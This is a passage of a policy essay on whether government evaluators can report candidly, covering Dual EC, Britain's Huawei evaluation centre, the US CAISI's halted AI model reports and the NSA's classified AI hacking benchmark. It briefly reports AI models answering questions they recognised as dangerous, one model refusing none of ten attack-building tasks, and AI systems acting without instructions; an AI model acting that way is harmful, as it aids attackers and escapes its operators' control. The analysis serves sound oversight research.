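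The NSA also had formal influence. Under a 1989 agreement, a working group with equal numbers from the NSA and NIST reviewed NIST's security techniques before publication. If the agencies disagreed, either could take the dispute to cabinet level, and NIST could not act until it was resolved. Felten thought people might have read this as giving the NSA a veto. The agreement was still in force when NIST adopted Dual EC, and the agencies replaced it in 2010.

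Readers of the 2006 standard could see little of the NSA's role. It listed two NIST employees as its authors, and Bernstein and colleagues found no document published at the time that identified the NSA as the source of Dual EC. NIST's civilian status gave the algorithm credibility but offered little protection, because the people best able to judge it worked for the NSA, which also had an interest in breaking encryption. The same problem could arise in AI testing, where NIST now has its own unit and the NSA also evaluates models.

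Outsiders could find the flaw without a security clearance or the NSA's cooperation because NIST had published the equations and both points. A secret AI test gives them nothing comparable to analyse. But publication alone did not fix the problem. Certicom's patent application was online for more than seven years before cryptographers publicised it, and NIST kept Dual EC for six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk. It acted only when the Snowden leaks gave people reason to believe that the NSA had taken advantage of the flaw.

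### What NIST changed

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, involve outside experts and hold open competitions, so that it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also urged NIST to seek changes to the requirement to consult the NSA wherever this limited NIST's independence. It did not tell NIST to stop consulting the agency, whose advice had strengthened other standards. Some of the experts wanted to go further. Preneel thought that ideally the law should no longer require NIST to coordinate with the NSA. Rivest suggested an initial team of about 40 cryptographers. He also wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of problems in any other standards. If the agency refused to answer, he thought NIST should schedule the replacement of any standard that had significant NSA input and lacked a public proof of security.

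NIST (2015) replied that it had put an extra $6 million into its cryptographic work and was reviewing its agreement with the NSA. It promised to publish all comments on draft standards, including the NSA's, where the law allowed. It also promised to let people appeal if they thought it had not followed its own procedures. In its final rules, NIST (2016) promised to name any agency whose employees had designed an algorithm, even if it couldn't name the individuals. Readers of a future standard should therefore be able to see when the NSA has designed part of it.

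The two agencies remain closely connected. NIST makes its own decisions under the 2016 rules, but the law still requires it to consult the NSA, and technical staff from both agencies meet every month. NIST said it would review and update the rules at least every five years, but its publication page for the rules (NIST, 2016) lists only the original edition.

NIST lost much of cryptographers' trust, but its standards remained in wide use. Kostyuk and Landau, writing in a Harvard law journal, note that serious breaks in approved standards are uncommon and give much of the credit to public vetting before adoption. Dual EC shows that vetting works only if the standards body acts on what outsiders find. NIST published the final text even though Gjøsteen and the Eindhoven researchers had already sent out their warnings.

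## The British centre that examined Huawei equipment

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), in Banbury, Oxfordshire, tested equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone and broadband operators. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its engineers, while GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, oversaw it. HCSEC published damaging findings about Huawei's products. GCHQ had not supplied those products, whereas the NSA had supplied the flawed product it defended.

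### Who paid and who was in charge

In 2005 BT, the former state telephone monopoly, signed a contract to buy routers and other equipment for its new network from Huawei. Officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The main worry was that the Chinese state might exploit weaknesses in the equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic. As more operators bought from Huawei, the government suggested an evaluation centre, which opened in November 2010.

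The Banbury engineers answered to both Huawei and GCHQ, whereas the Ankang doctors answered only to the police. Huawei paid the engineers' salaries, while GCHQ handled their security clearances and approved their programme of work. Permanent staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that members of the intelligence services must hold, so GCHQ could in effect veto an appointment. In 2013 the centre's director was a former deputy director of GCHQ. The team had only 22 people in January 2013 and 39 at the end of 2019.

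The committee had assumed that GCHQ ran the centre, and objected when it learned otherwise. It said that "a self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, or to be seen to provide it, and wanted GCHQ to employ the staff. GCHQ replied that Huawei employees could use the company's internal database of defects and had more influence over its engineers than outside contractors would. The committee answered that better engineering would not protect Britain against deliberately planted weaknesses. Huawei employees had not always had good access, as the company began to release all the code the centre needed only in March 2012.

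Kim Darroch, the prime minister's National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre after the committee's report of June 2013. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the published summary of his review, recommended leaving the staff on Huawei's payroll. Outsiders would have a harder time getting access because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers, and taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ came between Huawei and its customers. Darroch instead gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff, and proposed an oversight board and a yearly audit.

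### The Oversight Board and the audit

The government set up the Oversight Board in early 2014. Its chair sat on GCHQ's board and by 2018 also headed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that defends British networks. A senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, the other members were two more Huawei managers, the centre's managing director, the NCSC's technical director, several civil servants, and security chiefs from BT and Vodafone. Every member had ties to the government, Huawei or one of Huawei's customers. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could decide if members disagreed.

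The Board reported to the National Security Adviser once a year. Its terms of reference let the adviser decide who received the reports and did not promise publication, but the government published them. Each year from 2018 to 2021, the Board stated that it had not needed a confidential annex. Its members, including the Huawei executives, unanimously approved all four reports. The executives' approval is good evidence that the technical findings were accurate, because a company rarely endorses a detailed account of its own failings unless they are real.

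The accountancy firm Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year, using staff with the same clearance as the engineers. The auditors checked whether Huawei's headquarters could exert undue influence through the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, plan of work or reports. They found no major concerns, but some lapses. In 2019 Huawei received three reports, all on low-impact faults, before the NCSC and the operators did, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that the letter giving the centre's director authority over its money and staff expired in December 2020, and that Huawei was late replacing it. The Board also complained that a "contractual matter", which it did not explain, had limited the NCSC's choice of products to examine that year.

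The audit covered only the centre's independence from Huawei, and nobody audited its independence from GCHQ. The auditors had also agreed not to give an opinion on whether the overall arrangement was suitable or the engineers' tests were any good. GCHQ itself reviewed the engineers' competence and called their expertise world-class in each of the four reports.

### From full to limited assurance

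The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* advised the government that any national security risks from Huawei's role in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". The Board repeated this assurance in its 2017 report and withdrew it in July 2018.

The main reason was that the centre could not confirm that the code it examined matched the software in use. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into binary code, which the equipment runs. The Banbury engineers examined the source code, so to check that British networks used the same code, they had to build the product themselves and compare the result with Huawei's version. But Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code, and its developers could not reliably build the same product twice. If someone had added a function to the finished software, the engineers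 could have missed it because it would not have appeared in the source code they read. An AI evaluator has a similar problem if a developer releases a different version of a model from the one it submitted for testing.

| Report | What the Board told the government | Software matched to source code |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" | None reliably |
| July 2018 | "Only limited assurance" that risks had been sufficiently mitigated | One of four trial products |
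| March 2019 | "Limited assurance" that risks could be sufficiently mitigated in the long term | Still one, in a version that no British operator could install |
| September 2020 | Same as 2019 | Eight product builds |
| June 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality, and no mention of "limited assurance" | Eight product builds |

The engineers also found a lot of bad code. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence. In the software for one type of 4G base station, the centre found 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, in four different versions. A later release had only six copies but still seemed to contain code vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

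Huawei's own rules required programmers to use safe versions of the functions that copy data in memory. In some places the code used the name of a safe function but ran the unsafe one. The NCSC thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice". *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Skadden, called the UK government's report the most detailed public statement of concern any national government had made about the security of Huawei's products.

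Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering. During 2019 the centre still found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei introduced another major problem while repairing them. By 2021 Huawei had fixed all the individual flaws that the centre had reported the previous year. The Board still judged overall quality to be poor, but it gave almost none of the technical evidence that had filled many pages of the two previous reports. It also dropped the phrase "limited assurance". As far as readers could tell, no change in Huawei's engineering explained this. The NCSC said only that it expected to offer better assurance once Parliament had passed a new telecoms security law.

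In 2019 the Board explained that "limited assurance" referred to its doubt that Huawei's way of developing software would allow anyone to manage the risks in the long term. It was not commenting on the current security of British networks, which it did not consider more vulnerable than the year before.

The NCSC also said that it did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed there were no "backdoors" in its technology, but the report had not confirmed this. The NCSC's view applied only to the defects the centre had found, and the engineers could not rule out a back door in software they had been unable to match to its source code.

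The Board was candid, but it was slow to change its overall verdict. The centre first tried to match the software in 2011 and failed. In a 2016 report, it described many of the engineering problems, but Huawei rejected the findings. The Board still gave full assurance in 2016 and 2017. Its 2017 report described the matching problem, so a careful reader could have seen that the assurance was weaker than it sounded.

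### Whose interests the findings served

Huawei paid for the work and had the strongest motive to suppress the findings. It failed to do so largely because GCHQ controlled the security clearances, led the choice of senior staff and had the final say on the Board. The case is therefore good evidence that an evaluator can publish findings its funder dislikes if someone else controls appointments and reporting.

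The case is weaker evidence about GCHQ's own candour. GCHQ did not make or sell the equipment, and had little reason to hide a foreign supplier's defects. Reporting them could have embarrassed it somewhat, since in 2013 it had told the parliamentary committee it was confident that the British network had "not been at risk" at any stage. But the NCSC could also present the discovery of defects as a success, and in 2019 and 2020 it called this a sign of "the model working properly".

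GCHQ might have had another motive to keep some flaws secret, because Huawei's equipment was in use in 140 countries by 2013 and an agency that intercepts foreign communications could use an unpatched flaw in it. From 2012 the centre normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. In rare cases of national significance it could delay giving Huawei the details, and it did so in 2019. The stated purpose was to let British operators protect themselves first, which is reasonable. The Board disclosed the delay but not its length or the flaw involved, so outsiders couldn't check it the way Recorded Future had checked delays in China's vulnerability database. There is no public evidence that GCHQ used the centre's findings for spying.

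Britain depended on Huawei's equipment, so the findings caused problems at home, mainly for the operators, who had to replace circuit boards and take what the Board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. GCHQ never had to publish a damaging report about a product that it had made or that its own operations relied on. An agency that used an AI model for intelligence work would have much more to lose from an adverse finding. The Huawei reports are therefore a poor guide to how GCHQ, which has links to Britain's AI testing body, would behave in that position.

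### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

On 28 January 2020 the government announced that operators could keep using "high-risk vendors" under certain restrictions. The NCSC had put Huawei in that category, partly because of the company's large share of the British market (Technology's Legal Edge, 2020) and because American trade restrictions could affect the quality of its products (Conradi, Keogh and Santos, 2020). The government had promised to consider the Board's findings alongside other evidence, and after two public reports of "limited assurance" it still allowed Huawei a limited role in 5G.

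On 15 May the United States tightened its sanctions, restricting Huawei's use of American technology and software to make computer chips anywhere in the world. The NCSC (2020) revised its advice on 14 July. That day the British government banned operators from buying new Huawei equipment for 5G networks after 31 December 2020 and ordered them to remove all Huawei equipment from those networks by the end of 2027, as the law firm Baker McKenzie reported.

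Accounts of the reasoning behind the new advice differ slightly. *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the advice was essentially about whether Huawei could still supply and repair its equipment, and did not reflect a changed view of China's intentions. The Board's 2021 report puts more weight on testing, saying the NCSC feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance for some products.

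The centre's earlier work helps to explain that fear. The NCSC could offer even limited assurance only because the engineers knew the faults of the existing equipment well. Huawei was already replacing American components, and the Board warned that examining the redesigned hardware would take more effort and might limit how many products Britain could use. The centre was also on the American blacklist, as part of Huawei's British company, and had trouble buying test equipment until Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move it into a separate company in November 2020.

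The Board said it had no input into either 2020 decision. But the NCSC, whose head chaired the Board and whose staff supplied its technical assessments, advised the government on both. Ministers may also have weighed relations with Washington, which the technical advice did not cover. The defects alone had not persuaded them in January to remove Huawei, and the main change in the official reasoning by July was the American rule on chips.

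## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the halt to its reports

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main civilian evaluator of AI models. It is part of NIST, the standards agency that deferred to the NSA over Dual EC, and NIST is part of the Commerce Department. CAISI's host agency therefore has a commercial interest rather than an intelligence one. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the department's job of creating the conditions for economic growth could conflict with putting safety first.

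In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. CAISI has published at least three assessments since then, all of Chinese models.

### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department created the office in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes his complaint that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI systems secure. Enhancing American innovation is hard to combine with honest evaluation, which may hurt an American company.

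The mission also narrowed. CAISI now concentrates on national security risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, and on how far Chinese models trail American ones. By October 2026 it had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts CAISI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. Transformer also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, for a 2026 total of about $15 million. CAISI's experts are widely respected, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on aligning models. But no law requires companies or other agencies to act on what they find.

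### What the agreements allow

CAISI can test unreleased American models only if their developers agree. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* noted. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, but it did not list the evaluations.

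Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. Companies usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters on its inputs and outputs. When CAISI measured the hacking skills of several American models for a July 2026 report, it used versions with the filters off but the trained refusals still in place. The scores could therefore be lower than those someone could get after removing the refusals as well.

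The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret questions. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of government experts that CAISI convenes. Their involvement gives CAISI knowledge that a civilian standards agency would otherwise lack, as NIST lacked specialists in elliptic curves when it adopted Dual EC. The announcement does not name the member agencies or explain whether one of them could object to a finding before CAISI reports it.

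### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much an outsider can check when CAISI does publish. V4 Pro, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI (2026) tested it in April and published the results on 1 May. It used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, in five fields. Six of the nine appear here, with scores for two American models.

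| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Seen by a few outsiders | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | Yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
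| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (school mathematics competition) | Yes | 100% | 92% | 97% |

CAISI combined the scores using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and higher when ability is greater. A computer program looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once.

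CAISI then put the abilities on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by more than twelve, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old, and that China therefore trailed the United States by about eight months. DeepSeek's own figures had indicated that V4 Pro matched models that were only two months old.

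Outsiders can check much of this by downloading V4 Pro and repeating the public tests with the settings and spending limits that CAISI described. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one science benchmark to rule out setup mistakes. It said that it had committed to the benchmarks in advance and had not picked them for their results, but readers have only its word for this.

The eight-month figure is easier to dispute than the individual scores. V4 Pro came close to the American models on the public science and mathematics tests but fell far behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking challenges. Training on public questions might have inflated some of its scores. But the hacking challenges were public too, so the difficulty of the tasks may explain the gap better than their secrecy. When models all score above 90% in mathematics, there is little room for a difference to appear.

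CAISI also gave each of the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test among the nine, could count for as much as the three mathematics tests together. For the hacking challenges, CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with its statistical model. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private, so nobody outside can rerun it. It promised to describe PortBench and its statistical method more fully.

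The Commerce Department would have wanted to hear of a large American lead, which is a reason to read the headline figure with care. But CAISI also published findings that the department, its host, can't have welcomed. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it judged most comparable. In September 2025 CAISI had found that earlier DeepSeek models cost more and performed worse than American ones, so it was willing to report a change in China's favour.

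### Two directors and a deleted page

CAISI lost two directors within about three months. In April 2026 the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and removed him after four days. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that the removal came after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in conflict with the administration. A Commerce Department official instead told The Daily Signal that the department had "decided to move in a different direction" while Burns was still joining.

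If the press accounts are right, the White House removed Burns, a scientist, because of a past employer. An ordinary conflict-of-interest rule would have let him stay and recuse himself from work on Anthropic and OpenAI. Every later director could also see from his removal that the White House could dismiss them within a week.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* reports that the White House left CAISI off the list of agencies behind Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. In November CAISI still had no permanent director.

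In May the Commerce Department also deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that the department gave no explanation. News outlets had already covered the announcement, so the deletion hid little. In early December the announcement was still missing from NIST's list of CAISI's news, although the list included the DeepSeek evaluation from four days before the announcement.

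### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading AI models. The Journal's story, relayed by Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, cited several unnamed people familiar with the matter. Its headline referred to the White House and to growing national security concerns. Transformer later confirmed the halt but attributed it only to "the administration", so it is unclear which official gave the order.

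The timing suggests the order was part of a larger change. A week earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark for AI hacking skills. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that its research and evaluations continued as before.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to the White House chief of staff, the NSA's director and three cabinet secretaries. He praised the NSA's expertise and supported its new role, but asked that CAISI continue its work alongside the other agencies and that they allow its research to be published "to the extent possible".

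Budd argued that published findings help later researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had shown American businesses which Chinese models to avoid. He did not ask who had ordered the halt or why. His request also left the decision to the officials he was writing to, who could always reply that publishing was not possible.

No public answer to Budd is known. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In the autumn the Associated Press asked the White House specific questions about the centre and got only a general statement about American leadership in "SI".

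### What CAISI has published since

The complete halt ended on 17 July, just over five weeks after the Journal's story, when CAISI (2026) released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 23 July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute released a joint report on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI published an assessment of another Z.ai model on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

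The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The centre also published guidance that autumn. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST CAISSI, NSA SISC and CISA, 2026) with an NSA centre and the federal cybersecurity agency. Its ten recommendations cover how AI developers should handle incidents in which their systems act without instructions, and the last is to share information publicly. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is draft advice on measuring how much a model helps its user, and is open for comment until February 2027.

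Some test results now reach the public through a private partner. In October Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, released a benchmark developed with the centre, with 600 questions on chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The best model answered about 67% of the questions correctly, and models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

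The centre has not published a full report on an American model. Its known evaluations of particular models since the 2025 renaming all concern Chinese ones: the DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K3, and the two from Z.ai. Under its earlier name, it had reported on a joint pre-deployment test with the British institute. So the shift towards Chinese models came before the halt, and it is hard to tell how much the June 2026 order added to that shift.

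The new reports include American models as points of comparison. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software inside Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 achieved 21% of the possible goals, compared with 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CAISI ran the American models with their filters off. But it described safeguards, security and weaknesses mainly for the Chinese model, the report's subject.

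This resembles the Huawei case, where GCHQ published frank findings about a foreign supplier. CAISI's frankness about Chinese companies is poor evidence of how it would treat an adverse finding about OpenAI or Google, whose success the Commerce Department wants to promote. Readers can't learn much from its silence about American models either, because CAISI might have found nothing, found something serious or never tested the model in question. It has not said which models its 40 or more evaluations covered.

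The companies' own documents don't make up for the missing reports. Developers often publish a "system card" with a new model, summarising its tests. Transformer found that the cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Either CAISI found fewer problems, perhaps because it has far less money, or nobody reported the ones it found.

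Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Some critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry, while others think the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. An informal arrangement is harder to check than a formal one because it may leave no record of what the White House asked for.

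### Who lost sight of the findings

The halt created an unusual barrier to information, mostly between the government and everyone else. Agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce could presumably still see CAISI's work, and the five large developers could still receive test results for their own models because their agreements provide for sharing information.

Smaller companies were worse off. A firm that builds a medical or accounting product on someone else's model has no agreement with CAISI and must rely on what CAISI publishes. Reports on Chinese models resumed after just over a month, but CAISI still hasn't published a detailed report on an American model, though it published none in the year before the halt either.

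The halt deprived researchers of a check on their own measurements and delayed the explanations that CAISI had promised in May. The GLM-5.2 report supplied some of these in July, including an appendix on the statistics. It also showed that GLM-5.2 did 5 to 10% worse on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai had recommended, which helps anyone comparing results from different laboratories. PortBench itself is still private.

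Publication also lets outsiders notice discrepancies and ask about them. CAISI's July report gave GLM-5.2 a score of about 21% on ExploitBench, while the joint report with Britain, published six days later, gave 24% and did not explain the difference. The difference does not change any conclusion.

The halt affected some allied institutes more than others. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing, and the two were working together on Kimi K3 within weeks of the halt. The British institute also published its own analysis, in which GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on one set of hacking tasks. CAISI had reached the same conclusion about GLM-5.2's hacking skills overall. The two bodies cooperate too closely to be fully independent of each other, but they answer to different governments. Testing bodies without such close ties to CAISI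 depended more on its public reports.

Congress seems to have learned of the halt from the press, since Budd wrote that he was responding to "reports". The halt came while lawmakers were deciding what to do with the office. One bill before the House science committee, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI's role into law, raise its authorised funding to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST. Members could judge whether CAISI deserved the money only from work they could see or from private briefings.

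Agencies that could see the findings did not necessarily use them. Transformer reports that CAISI had apparently tested an Anthropic model days before the Commerce Department blocked access to the company's Mythos and Fable. Advisers, cabinet members and business leaders with access to the president were fighting over that decision, and CAISI's results seem to have had little influence on it. Officials can also ignore a published report, but then they have to explain themselves to people who have read it.

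### The case for keeping reports secret

The most serious argument for the halt is that such reports can guide criminals to the models most useful for hacking. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 said it was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking and had refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks. A criminal could read this, download the model for free and remove whatever safeguards it had.

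The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was similarly detailed. Its testers had the model attack a simulated company network that an expert would need about 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it initial access.

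The same information helps defenders. The Kimi K3 report came out before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so companies had a few days' warning. Skilled attackers can run such tests themselves, but small businesses usually can't. The evaluators published scores and limitations, including that the simulated network had no active defenders, but they described the network only in outline and didn't publish a working attack.

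CAISI has published detailed assessments of these Chinese models and none of the American ones. If fear of helping attackers were the main reason for the halt, one would expect CAISI to have kept quiet about the Chinese models first. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but OpenAI or Anthropic can add filters to its own model or cut off a customer who misuses it, so a report on one of their models would usually help criminals less.

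National security could justify this pattern in other ways. A report on an unreleased American model might show China what the model can do, and describing a broken safeguard would be dangerous until the company had repaired it. These reasons justify delaying a report until the release or the repair, but not withholding it permanently. A government that wanted to spare American companies embarrassment might also follow this pattern. Without a published reason for the order, outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

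## The National Security Agency as tester of frontier AI models

On 2 June 2026, a week before the press reported the halt to CAISI's reports, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA's director the final decision on which AI models have dangerous hacking skills. The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it has a use for the skills it measures. The order is public, but officials have kept the framework for carrying it out secret, and most accounts of how the NSA has treated unreleased models come from anonymous sources.

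### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers testing. It gave three officials 60 days to build the system: the Treasury secretary, the defense secretary acting through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary acting through the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They had to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST.

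Clause (a) requires a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A classified benchmark is a set of tests whose content, scoring or results are state secrets. This benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold even if it could help someone make a biological weapon.

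The NSA's director makes the determination. Read strictly, the sentence lets the director set the threshold, but press accounts such as Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* take it to cover individual models too. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director need not consult NIST, which houses CAISI, although officials had to consult NIST on the system's design.

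Under the same clause, officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order sets no criteria for what is appropriate. A developer may therefore never learn its model's score or how far the score was from the threshold.

Clause (b) covers the voluntary part of the order. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before an early release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and it can help choose those partners. The government could therefore have a model for more than 30 days before the public does, although many press accounts describe the 30 days as running up to public release.

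An earlier draft allowed 90 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, Trump rejected that draft hours before a planned signing ceremony in May, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the shorter period because companies could comply without delaying their releases.

Under clause (c), Section 3 cannot be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the clause does not limit the government's other powers. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the same month the administration used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Any developer deciding whether to volunteer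 a model knew that the government had another way to stop a release.

| Step in Section 3 | Who decides | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the classified benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Cannot see it unless officials choose to share it |
| Setting the threshold and designating a model | NSA director, after consulting others | Cannot decline; the order provides no appeal |
| Sharing the assessment | Officials, "as appropriate" | Cannot insist on seeing it |
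| Asking about a model under development | Developer | Can decline |
| Giving up to 30 days' access | Developer | Can decline |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | Can decline |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, an American policy group, described the result in a post that Breaking Defense quotes: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." He is clearly right about models already on sale, which the NSA can test as any customer could. To test a model before release, the agency needs the developer to hand it over, so a developer that declines can probably delay the label but not avoid it.

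The order attaches no penalty to the label. It even directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. But customers could take the label as a warning or as a mark of quality, and a developer that thought the label was wrong would have trouble proving it without the questions or the score. Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

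### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms as attendees. The AI Now Institute, a research group, also names Google.

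Three people familiar with the discussions said the administration would not publish the document, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House declined to comment. People at the meeting told Semafor that officials nevertheless planned a public event later that month to promote the document.

Even the companies may not have a copy of the final version. They had seen a draft and sent back changes, but officials at the August meeting did not let anyone scan or photograph the finished text. So when Mitchell spoke to sources in September, the companies were largely relying on memory. A developer that thought officials had broken their own rules would struggle to quote the rule. Human Rights Watch faced a similar problem when it could not find the Ankang hospitals' admission regulations.

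Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people. They told Mitchell in August that it defines a covered model as a closed-source model (one whose weights the developer does not release) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. One source later said the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

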